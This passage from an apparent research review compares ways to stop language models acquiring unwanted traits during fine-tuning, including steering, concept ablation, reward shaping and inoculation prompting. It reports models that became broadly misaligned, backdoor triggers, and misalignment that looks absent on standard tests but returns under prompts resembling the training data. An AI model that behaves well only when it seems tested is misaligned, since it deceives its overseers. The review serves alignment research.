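Strong steering at inference often damages the text. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found that increasing the steering coefficient strengthened a trait only up to a point, after which the trait weakened. The layer where steering affects a trait most can also be one where it makes the text less coherent. *ORBIT* (2026) tested a vector for humour and sycophancy on Llama-3.1-8B and found that adding it at layer 16 had the largest effect, but coherence fell to 50 out of 100.

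The method's developers compared adding and subtracting in September 2025, on a task where the developer wants to keep most of what the model learns. They taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events after December 2023, each phrased as 20 short conversations. Such training can make a model more willing to invent things, because a true fact it has never seen looks much like a made-up one. They then chose the coefficient for each method that returned hallucination to its level before training, about 20 out of 100:

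| Method | Coefficient | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | about 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 93% |
| Subtracting the hallucination vector afterwards | 2.0 | 37% |
| Adding it during fine-tuning | 1.25 | 79% |

Subtraction also substantially lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Preventative steering largely preserved those scores, but it lowered accuracy by 14 points on the facts the model was supposed to learn.

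A second experiment tested steering on data that doesn't teach the trait. In the toy calculation, if such data fits a score of 0 and the vector supplies 1, w should fall to −1. The developers fine-tuned the same model on correct medical answers and on answers it had written itself. Steering against sycophancy and hallucination lowered both traits from their usual levels to about zero. The malice score was already near zero and stayed there, and MMLU scores barely changed. Adding a trait direction to every training run as a precaution therefore trains the model away from the trait, and a knowledge test may not show what else has changed.

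### Effects on refusal

Tang, Murillo and colleagues looked for such changes in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They trained three models on data that teaches sycophancy or hallucination and added the matching vector at one layer, with coefficients from 0 to 3. MMLU scores varied by no more than 2.1 percentage points within any series of runs, and coherence stayed level or rose slightly. Refusal changed much more. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set of attacks:

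| Model | Trait | HarmBench attack success, no steering | HarmBench attack success, coefficient 3 | Trait score, coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | hallucination | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | hallucination | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | hallucination | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | sycophancy | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | sycophancy | 20% | 14% | 59.8 |
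| Qwen2.5-14B | sycophancy | 48% | 48% | 76.4 |

Without steering, the trait scores were between 89 and 100. The hallucination vector restored refusal more than it prevented hallucination. Most of the improvement in refusal came at coefficients of 1.25 or less, where all three models still scored above 96 for hallucination. In the two smaller models, but not the largest, steering against sycophancy suppressed sycophancy more than steering against hallucination suppressed hallucination.

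Much of the improvement probably reversed damage from the training data. Before steering, the Llama model trained on hallucinations complied with 61% of the attacks, compared with 8% for the one trained on sycophancy. The two Qwen models showed similar gaps. Training on confident answers to every question may teach a model not to decline, and the hallucination vector may partly represent answering instead of declining. Tang and colleagues don't test this explanation. They give no HarmBench results for the models before fine-tuning, so it isn't clear whether steering restored the original level of refusal or went beyond it.

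A model that refuses more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones, but the audit did not measure this. It used XSTest, a set of prompts designed to reveal excessive caution, but counted only the answers to the unsafe prompts. At high coefficients, the Qwen models trained on hallucination data still complied with about 25 to 30% of those prompts (7B) and 37 to 43% (14B), even as their HarmBench rates approached zero.

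For sycophancy, steering made the models look safer on some benchmarks and less safe on others, so a developer who used only one could have reached the wrong conclusion. In Llama, attack success rose on HarmBench while compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, attack success on HarmBench ended where it began. Its score on StrongREJECT, another test of harmful compliance, fell from 67% to 61%, while its compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%.

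Each result comes from a single training run, with no confidence intervals, and the coefficients were fairly widely spaced. Chance could explain the small sycophancy shifts and the shape of the Llama hallucination results, where attack success fell to 14.5% at a coefficient of 2.25 and rose again to 22.0% at 3. Chance is much less likely to explain the drops of 39 to 85 points in all three models.

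### Comparison with other defences

Whether these costs are acceptable depends on what else a developer could do. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared preventative steering with four other kinds of defence. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, which are standard ways to cause emergent misalignment. The other defences were:

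- a KL penalty, which raises the loss when the model's token probabilities move away from the original model's;
- a similar penalty on changes in its activations;
- mixing harmless chat examples into the training data, equal to 5% of the dataset;
- inoculation prompting, which asks for malice in the system prompt during training.

They also tried a more selective way of mixing in chat data. For each chat example, they compared how well the aligned model and several deliberately misaligned models predicted the answer. They kept the examples where the misaligned models did worst relative to the aligned one, then removed refusals because these had made the trained models less coherent.

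A provider of fine-tuning services may want to prevent broad misalignment while letting customers teach the narrow task, even an odd one, so the researchers measured both. These are averages over the four datasets:

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
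| Penalty on activation changes | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random chat data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Selected chat data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |

Preventative steering, with a malice vector and a coefficient of 5, did best on general questions. Its effect on how well the model learned the narrow task varied. The model still wrote insecure code about as often as without steering, but misaligned answers to legal questions fell from 22.7% to 3.9%. A developer who had included the bad legal advice by accident would welcome that drop. Kaczér and colleagues count it as a drawback, and prefer selected chat data overall because the model still learned the narrow task.

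A different coefficient might have changed the comparison. On medical advice, a coefficient of 1 cut general misalignment from 19.8% to 2.5% without reducing the narrow behaviour, whereas a coefficient of 5 cut general misalignment to 0.2% but also reduced the narrow behaviour by almost half. On insecure code, 55% of the general answers were incoherent at a coefficient of 1, compared with 19% without steering and 3% at a coefficient of 5. These are single runs, so some of the variation may be chance, but no one coefficient suited every dataset.

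Steering had a clearer advantage on general questions in the 32-billion-parameter model. After training on medical advice, 0.4% of the model's general answers were misaligned with steering, compared with 7.9% with selected chat data at the same 5% share. The larger model also learned much less of the narrow behaviour under steering, which cut misaligned medical answers from 64% to 3%. Raising the share of selected chat data to 50% also reduced general misalignment to 0.4%, while preserving the narrow behaviour.

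The test may favour the chat-data methods, because Dubiński and colleagues' mixed-data models also passed the standard questions. Kaczér and colleagues asked those questions in three formats, which is a limited check for hidden misalignment.

Steering had mixed results on harmless tasks. The model learned arithmetic with redefined operators, such as a plus sign that means multiplication, about as well as without steering. With the KL penalty, it couldn't learn this at all. Steering helped with questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Accuracy averaged 48.9% over five runs, compared with 40.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that the vector may reduce overfitting.

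Adding a malice vector during reinforcement learning stopped the model from improving. When the researchers rewarded a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for correct answers to school maths problems, accuracy rose from 66% to 91%. With the vector added during training, accuracy stayed at 66% with a coefficient of 1 and fell to 38% with a coefficient of 5. In supervised fine-tuning, the responses are fixed, so the vector changes only how well the model predicts them. But in reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses while the vector distorts its activations, which may leave few good answers to reward. Mixing in selected or random chat data instead would avoid this problem, and random chat data preserved the gain in accuracy.

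### Choosing the layer and the trait

The number of layers steered may explain why hallucination results differ so much. In the new-facts experiment, the developers steered at every layer and returned hallucination to its starting level. Grant and colleagues steered at one layer of the same model and lowered the hallucination score only from 99 to 86, even with a coefficient of 9. Tang and colleagues also had limited success with one layer. But both studies trained on deliberate hallucinations, which teach the trait much more strongly than true facts do, so the data may account for part of the difference.

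Developers also have to know which trait to prevent. A malice vector works against emergent misalignment from insecure code because the broad behaviour that results is malicious, even though the code contains no malicious talk. A wrong guess gives little protection. When Grant and colleagues trained on malicious data with a sycophancy vector, the malice score was 81 even at a coefficient of 5. A malice vector of the same strength worked better on sycophantic data, lowering the sycophancy score from 94 to 59.

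They could have predicted both results before training by checking whether the added vector reversed the gradient's push along the trait. This check takes far less compute than fine-tuning, but it can be wrong. For hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B, the vector strongly reversed the push but gave little protection.

When the trait is unknown, a developer could first project the dataset onto several trait directions and then steer against the traits that stand out. This would not have helped with Hadley and Gultepe's number sequences, because the hidden animal preference was not detectable in their activations.

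## Removing a concept direction during fine-tuning, and related interventions

Preventative steering adds an unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed in July 2025, removes the trait instead, so the model has to learn the training data without it. Developers can also discourage a trait through the training objective, the prompt or the data.

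### Removing a direction in every forward pass

Concept ablation has four steps:

1. Choose one or more directions for concepts the model shouldn't rely on.
2. During training, remove those directions from the activations every time the model processes an example.
3. Update the weights as usual.
4. Stop removing the directions when training ends.

The second step uses the formula that Soligo and colleagues applied to finished models. For a direction v of length one, it replaces each activation h with

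h' = h − (v · h)v

If v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the projection of h onto v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2v from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. After the same subtraction, every activation has a projection of zero, so the later layers can't use v to distinguish a malicious answer from a kind one, but they still receive the part of each activation at right angles to v.

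The removal also affects what the earlier layers learn. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h', the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to h as

g − (v · g)v

For g = (1, 2), this is (−0.32, 0.24), which has no component along v. The earlier layers therefore get no signal to raise or lower the projection at that point.

Removing the direction v does not completely block learning along it. Later layers can write along v again, so it helps to remove the direction at several layers. The weights can also drift along v because Adam, a common optimiser, rescales each entry of the gradient separately. Adam's first step uses only the sign of each entry, so it turns the update (0.32, −0.24), which has no component along v, into (1, −1), which has a component of −0.2 along v.

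Adding v doesn't block the gradient at all. It changes how much error remains to be corrected. Suppose again that the data fits best at a trait score of 3, the weights start by supplying 0, and the loss is half the squared error:

| During training | Score the weights supply at the end | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3 | 0 |
| Add 3v | 0 | 0 |
| Remove v | 0 | 4.5 |
| Subtract 3v | 6 | 0 |

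Adding and removing v both keep the trait out of the weights in this example, but removal leaves the error in place, so training still pushes the model to fit the data in some other way. Removal would also leave the trait in a model that already had it, because the weights would stay at their starting values. Its advantage is that it doesn't require choosing a coefficient.

### Results with persona directions

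*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) summarises the original results. Casademunt and colleagues took directions from SAEs and from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Ablating the PCA directions cut misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. According to Nadaf, the method needs a finished misaligned model to get its directions, so a developer has to do the harmful training once before preventing it.

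No other team seems to have repeated that procedure, but Nadaf tested the same operation with the persona directions taken from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. After ordinary training on bad advice, 27.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. Removing the persona directions throughout training reduced this rate to 0.0% and made the answers more coherent, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Removing the persona directions was much less effective on an already misaligned model, where it had eliminated only 36% of the misalignment.

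The persona directions overlap with one that represents the ordinary assistant character, so removing them might have worked by disrupting that character. Nadaf repeated the training after taking out this overlap, and misalignment was still zero. However, the random control matched the number of directions but not how much of the model's activity they carry, so it doesn't rule out that removing any heavily used directions would have some effect.

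The ablation also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. The share of answers that followed the training data fell from 90% to zero, far more than the five-percentage-point maximum Nadaf had set in advance. This would help a developer who had included bad advice by accident, but one who wanted to teach the model an unusual skill might lose it. A model trained on harmless data kept its task under the same ablation, but this is weak evidence that useful skills survive because Nadaf measured both tasks with the judge's alignment score.

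Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA while keeping the training orthogonal to a single persona direction. Nadaf reports that this constraint cut misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while using a random direction instead gave 4.4%. The starting rate is low, and it depends on LoRA. When they trained all the weights on the same data, only about 0.3% of answers were misaligned, so there was almost no misalignment to prevent.

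Ablation changes both the activations the later layers receive and the gradient the earlier layers receive. The change to the activations seems to account for most of its effect. When Nadaf removed the persona directions only from the weight gradient, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the removal, though these runs trained fewer of the weight matrices. Similarly, when Grant and colleagues removed the malice component from the gradient at every layer, the model still became malicious.

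The choice of direction may matter more than these results suggest. Drake and Eberstadt compared persona directions from models trained on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They first rescaled the activations to even out their variation across directions, since a few dominant directions can make unrelated vectors look similar. The cosine similarity was 0.27 between the code and medical directions and 0.03 to 0.12 for the other five pairs. By comparison, directions from repeated runs on code had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84.

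In an already misaligned medical model, removing its own direction cut misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, but removing the code model's direction didn't help. Removing a direction derived from one harmful dataset may therefore give little protection against another. Nadaf's directions may be more general because they come from descriptions of a reckless speaker instead of a particular misaligned model.

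### Subtracting the direction or penalising its use

Subtracting a fixed amount of v during fine-tuning can have the opposite effect to ablating it. Drake and Eberstadt trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice and steered it away from the misaligned persona throughout training. With the stronger of two steering settings, 49.7% of the model's answers were misaligned after training, compared with 24.2% without steering. Steering with random vectors of the same size gave 15.5 to 19.4%. The result held in all three training runs.

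This follows from the table above. If the developer subtracts 3 from the trait score during training, the weights have to contribute 6 to fit the data, and the extra 3 remains when the subtraction stops.

Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing a persona direction works when the training data is covertly harmful, like insecure code, and can backfire when it is openly harmful, like bad medical advice. Their experiment supports this for subtracting the direction. Nadaf's success with bad advice suggests that fully removing it has a different effect, though Nadaf used a larger model and LoRA instead of training all the weights.

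A developer can also penalise changes in the activations instead of editing them. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a penalty that keeps a small set of features close to their values in the original model. The penalty suppressed misalignment while the model still learned the narrow task, and the same features worked for several kinds of harmful data. With longer training, however, misalignment could return, because the model had learned to avoid the penalised features through changes in earlier layers. Nadaf notes a similar result from the work on persona vectors, where a model trained with a penalty on a trait direction learned the trait along other directions.

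Nadaf saw no such return during a second pass through the data with full ablation. Two passes are a short test, and here too the model could learn another way to reduce the error that ablation leaves uncorrected.

### Explaining a concept away

Bhalla and colleagues propose a common explanation for steering, inoculation prompting, data filtering and changes to the reward. Their starting point is a standard result about training that maximises a reward r while penalising departures from the original model π₀. The ideal result is

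π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Training makes a response more likely according to its reward. If the reward combines separate concepts, such as accuracy and flattery, it can be written as a sum:

log π*(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + (1/β) Σ log cᵢ(x, y) + K(x)

Here cᵢ is the score for concept i, and K(x) doesn't depend on the response. To stop the model from learning an unwanted concept u, the developer has to cancel the term log c_u. Bhalla and colleagues call this explaining the concept away, because something other than the weights then accounts for the concept in the preferred responses.

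Reward shaping cancels the term directly:

r'(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ s_u(x, y)

The score s_u can be a projection onto a trait direction, the activation of an SAE feature or the output of a probe. Suppose a flattering answer gets a reward of 3, of which 2 comes from the flattery, and a plain answer gets 2. If the original model gives them equal probability and β is 1, training makes the flattering answer e^(3 − 2) ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the plain one. With λ = 1 and a flattery score of 2, the flattering answer's reward falls to 1, and training makes it about 0.37 times as likely as the plain one. A large enough λ can make the model less flattering than it was before training.

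Steering and prompting make the concept more likely before the weights have changed. For DPO, Bhalla and colleagues write the loss on a preference pair as

−log σ(βΔ + λA)

Δ measures how much the model has shifted towards the chosen response since training began. A measures how much more the steering vector or prompt favours the chosen response than the rejected one. The gradient is scaled by 1 − σ(βΔ + λA). At the start of training, Δ is zero, so this factor is 0.5 without an intervention. If λA is 2, the factor is about 0.12, because the vector or prompt already accounts for most of the preference.

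Data filtering removes the examples, or parts of examples, in which the concept appears to explain the preference. The concept then no longer predicts which response is better.

Bhalla and colleagues also count concept ablation among the methods their framework covers, but it fits less well. Their derivation is for adding a direction, which accounts for the trait by making it more likely, whereas ablation makes the trait unavailable and leaves it unexplained. The framework also assumes that concepts are independent, which is often false.

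### Five planted traits

To test the framework, Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits, one at a time, in the training data of Llama-3.1-8B: frequent mentions of goblins, cheerfulness, avoidance of conflict, formality and overconfidence. For each trait, they rewrote about 5% of the SFT responses (87,000) to show it. They also replaced about 5% of the preference pairs (13,680) with pairs in which the chosen response showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral.

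They then built a difference-of-means direction for each trait and tried four interventions during DPO: steering with the direction, subtracting its score from the reward, inoculation prompting, and removing individual words that scored highly. All four could substantially reduce the planted traits. Word-level filtering was less reliable for the four broad traits, probably because traits such as formality and overconfidence run through a whole response. It suited the goblin habit better, which depends on particular words.

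The test was easier than a real case because the researchers knew which trait to look for, and because GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the planted preference pairs and the examples used to derive the directions. The directions detected the traits almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 0.96 to 1.00. But the direction for avoiding conflict scored only 0.20 out of 2 as a steering vector, making it another direction that detects a trait well but is poor at changing behaviour.

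The methods ranked differently on Dolci, the real preference dataset for OLMo 3, where the researchers tried to stop DPO from increasing the use of bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal lines and long dashes. Word-level filtering and reward shaping worked best, presumably because these habits are confined to a few tokens. But an intervention against one habit usually reduced the others too. Interventions that used scores from SAE features were more selective but reduced formatting less overall.

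Refusal was harder to restore. Training on Dolci had made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusal of harmful requests without increasing refusal of harmless ones.

Steering towards refusal on the chosen responses weakened the refusal direction, so the same vector had less effect on the trained model. Steering worked better when the researchers added the direction while the model processed the rejected responses, which were often refusals. The vector then accounted for the refusals that DPO was teaching the model to avoid.

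The interventions were least effective on behaviours tied to particular prompts. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent the flattery about physics, the peculiar fan fiction, the recognition of benchmark questions and the invented links. The best intervention reduced each on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. Flattery about physics combines a subject with a manner, so a general sycophancy score measures it poorly. Reward shaping against general sycophancy only returned this flattery to its level before DPO, which was already high, and stronger settings lowered the model's accuracy on other tasks.

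### Inoculation prompting

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add to the training examples a short system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, and leave it out when they test the model. Inoculation prompting needs no access to activations, so they could use it on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

In the first test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with an instruction to speak Spanish answered new questions in English, often in capitals. A model trained with an instruction to use capitals answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. However, inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish in this way also made it learn capitals less well, which didn't happen in Qwen2.5-7B.

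In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When only the Spanish examples included an instruction to speak Spanish during training, the model never answered new questions in Spanish.

Inoculation also works on broader traits. A single sentence describing a malicious assistant greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, answers that cheat on tasks, and unusual aesthetic preferences. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in all three cases. In this respect, inoculation did better than Nadaf's ablation, which eliminated both the narrow and the broad behaviour.

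Tan and colleagues think that the prompt makes the data less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model in general. Several results support this:

- For insecure code, both a general description of malice and a specific description of faulty code worked. A similar prompt that didn't mention the faults had no such effect.
- A prompt that relied on an invented association worked only after the researchers had taught the model that association.
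- In a backdoored dataset, a prompt worked if it described the existence of an unusual trigger, even without naming it. Prompts that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective.

Nadaf found that an inoculation prompt also weakened the first training step's push towards misaligned answers. A scrambled version of the same length had about a tenth of the effect.

Results for inoculation vary. When Drake and Eberstadt used it with insecure code in Qwen2.5-32B, misalignment fell from 4.75% to 0.0%. In the comparison by Kaczér and colleagues, it removed well under half of the misalignment, far less than preventative steering did. The two studies used different models, data, question formats and prompts, so it isn't clear which of these caused the difference in results.

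### Suppressed behaviour can return

A model may also learn to associate the trait with the training prompt. It then behaves well on standard questions but badly when a prompt resembles its training data, which Dubiński and colleagues call conditional misalignment. In their experiments with mixed data, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers only from 25.0% to 22.3% when the prompt resembled that code.

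They also trained models on recipes in which only fish dishes contained poison. When poisonous recipes made up a fifth of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave misaligned answers to three related versions of those questions between 1.4% and 8.7% of the time.

Further training on harmless conversations worked better. After training on 10,000 of them, a GPT-4o model previously trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, even when the prompt resembled the code data.

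One of the original control datasets for emergent misalignment has the same problem. In it, users ask for insecure code for teaching purposes, and these requests work much like an inoculation prompt. GPT-4.1 models trained on this data looked normal on the standard test, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the questions had a similar educational framing. For GPT-4o, the rate was 0.3%.

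Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation prompting with a dataset that leads GPT-4.1 to identify as Adolf Hitler when a question has a certain format. Without inoculation, the model did so 31% of the time in that format. Inoculation reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. When the researchers restored the inoculation prompt at test time, the rate was close to 100%. Some prompts that shared only a few words with it, or gave the opposite instruction, also brought the behaviour back, though this varied greatly between runs.

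Training a model on its own answers reduces the risk. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on deliberately wrong trivia answers and then asked general questions under the original inoculation prompt. It gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% of the time if another model had written them. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped, but neither measure solved the problem completely.

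Since opposite instructions can bring a behaviour back, the wording of a prompt is an unreliable guide to its effect. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, compared wording with activations. They trained Qwen models on five kinds of harmful advice with an inoculation prompt, then tested each model under many system prompts. They recorded the activation h at the last token before the answer and compared it with μ, the average activation at the same position over the training examples:

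similarity of prompt t = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

They did the same for models inoculated against capital letters. The table shows the rank correlation between similarity and how often the suppressed behaviour returned:

| Behaviour | Model | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
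| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The activation measure did better in every case. Kwon and colleagues measured similarity and behaviour on different questions, but they chose the layer with the highest correlation, which somewhat favours the method. Their prompts also included direct requests for bad advice, which could make even an ordinary model misbehave, so some of the correlation for misalignment may not depend on the inoculation. Li, Dai and colleagues similarly found that questions closer to the training data, as measured by activations, drew more harmful answers.

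### Whether activation methods carry the same risk

If a steering vector works like a prompt, preventative steering could also leave a trait that returns in some contexts. The model learns from malicious data while a malice vector is present, so a prompt that produces similar activations might bring the malice back. The malice that remained in Grant and colleagues' steered model did depend on the system prompt.

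Ablation may be less prone to this problem because it removes the activations' component along v during training, and an ordinary prompt is unlikely to reproduce that state at every token. But anything the model learns through other directions could still become tied to prompts that resemble the training data.

No published experiment seems to have tested this systematically. Nadaf came closest, using a model whose weights had been edited after training to remove the persona directions. An inoculation-style prompt raised that model's preference for misaligned answers above Nadaf's threshold for a relapse. Nadaf did not repeat the test on the model trained with ablation. That model gave no bad advice even in the field it had been trained on, where conditional misalignment should be easiest to find. However, the ablation may have removed its ability to portray a bad character at all, which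 Nadaf did not test either.

Apart from the limited check by Kaczér and colleagues, the studies give little evidence. For example, Bhalla and colleagues measured the planted traits on ordinary benchmark prompts. A direct test would be to train models with steering, ablation and inoculation on the same data, then question each one with prompts increasingly different from that data. The activation measure from Kwon and colleagues could help choose those prompts, but they have only shown that it works for inoculated models.
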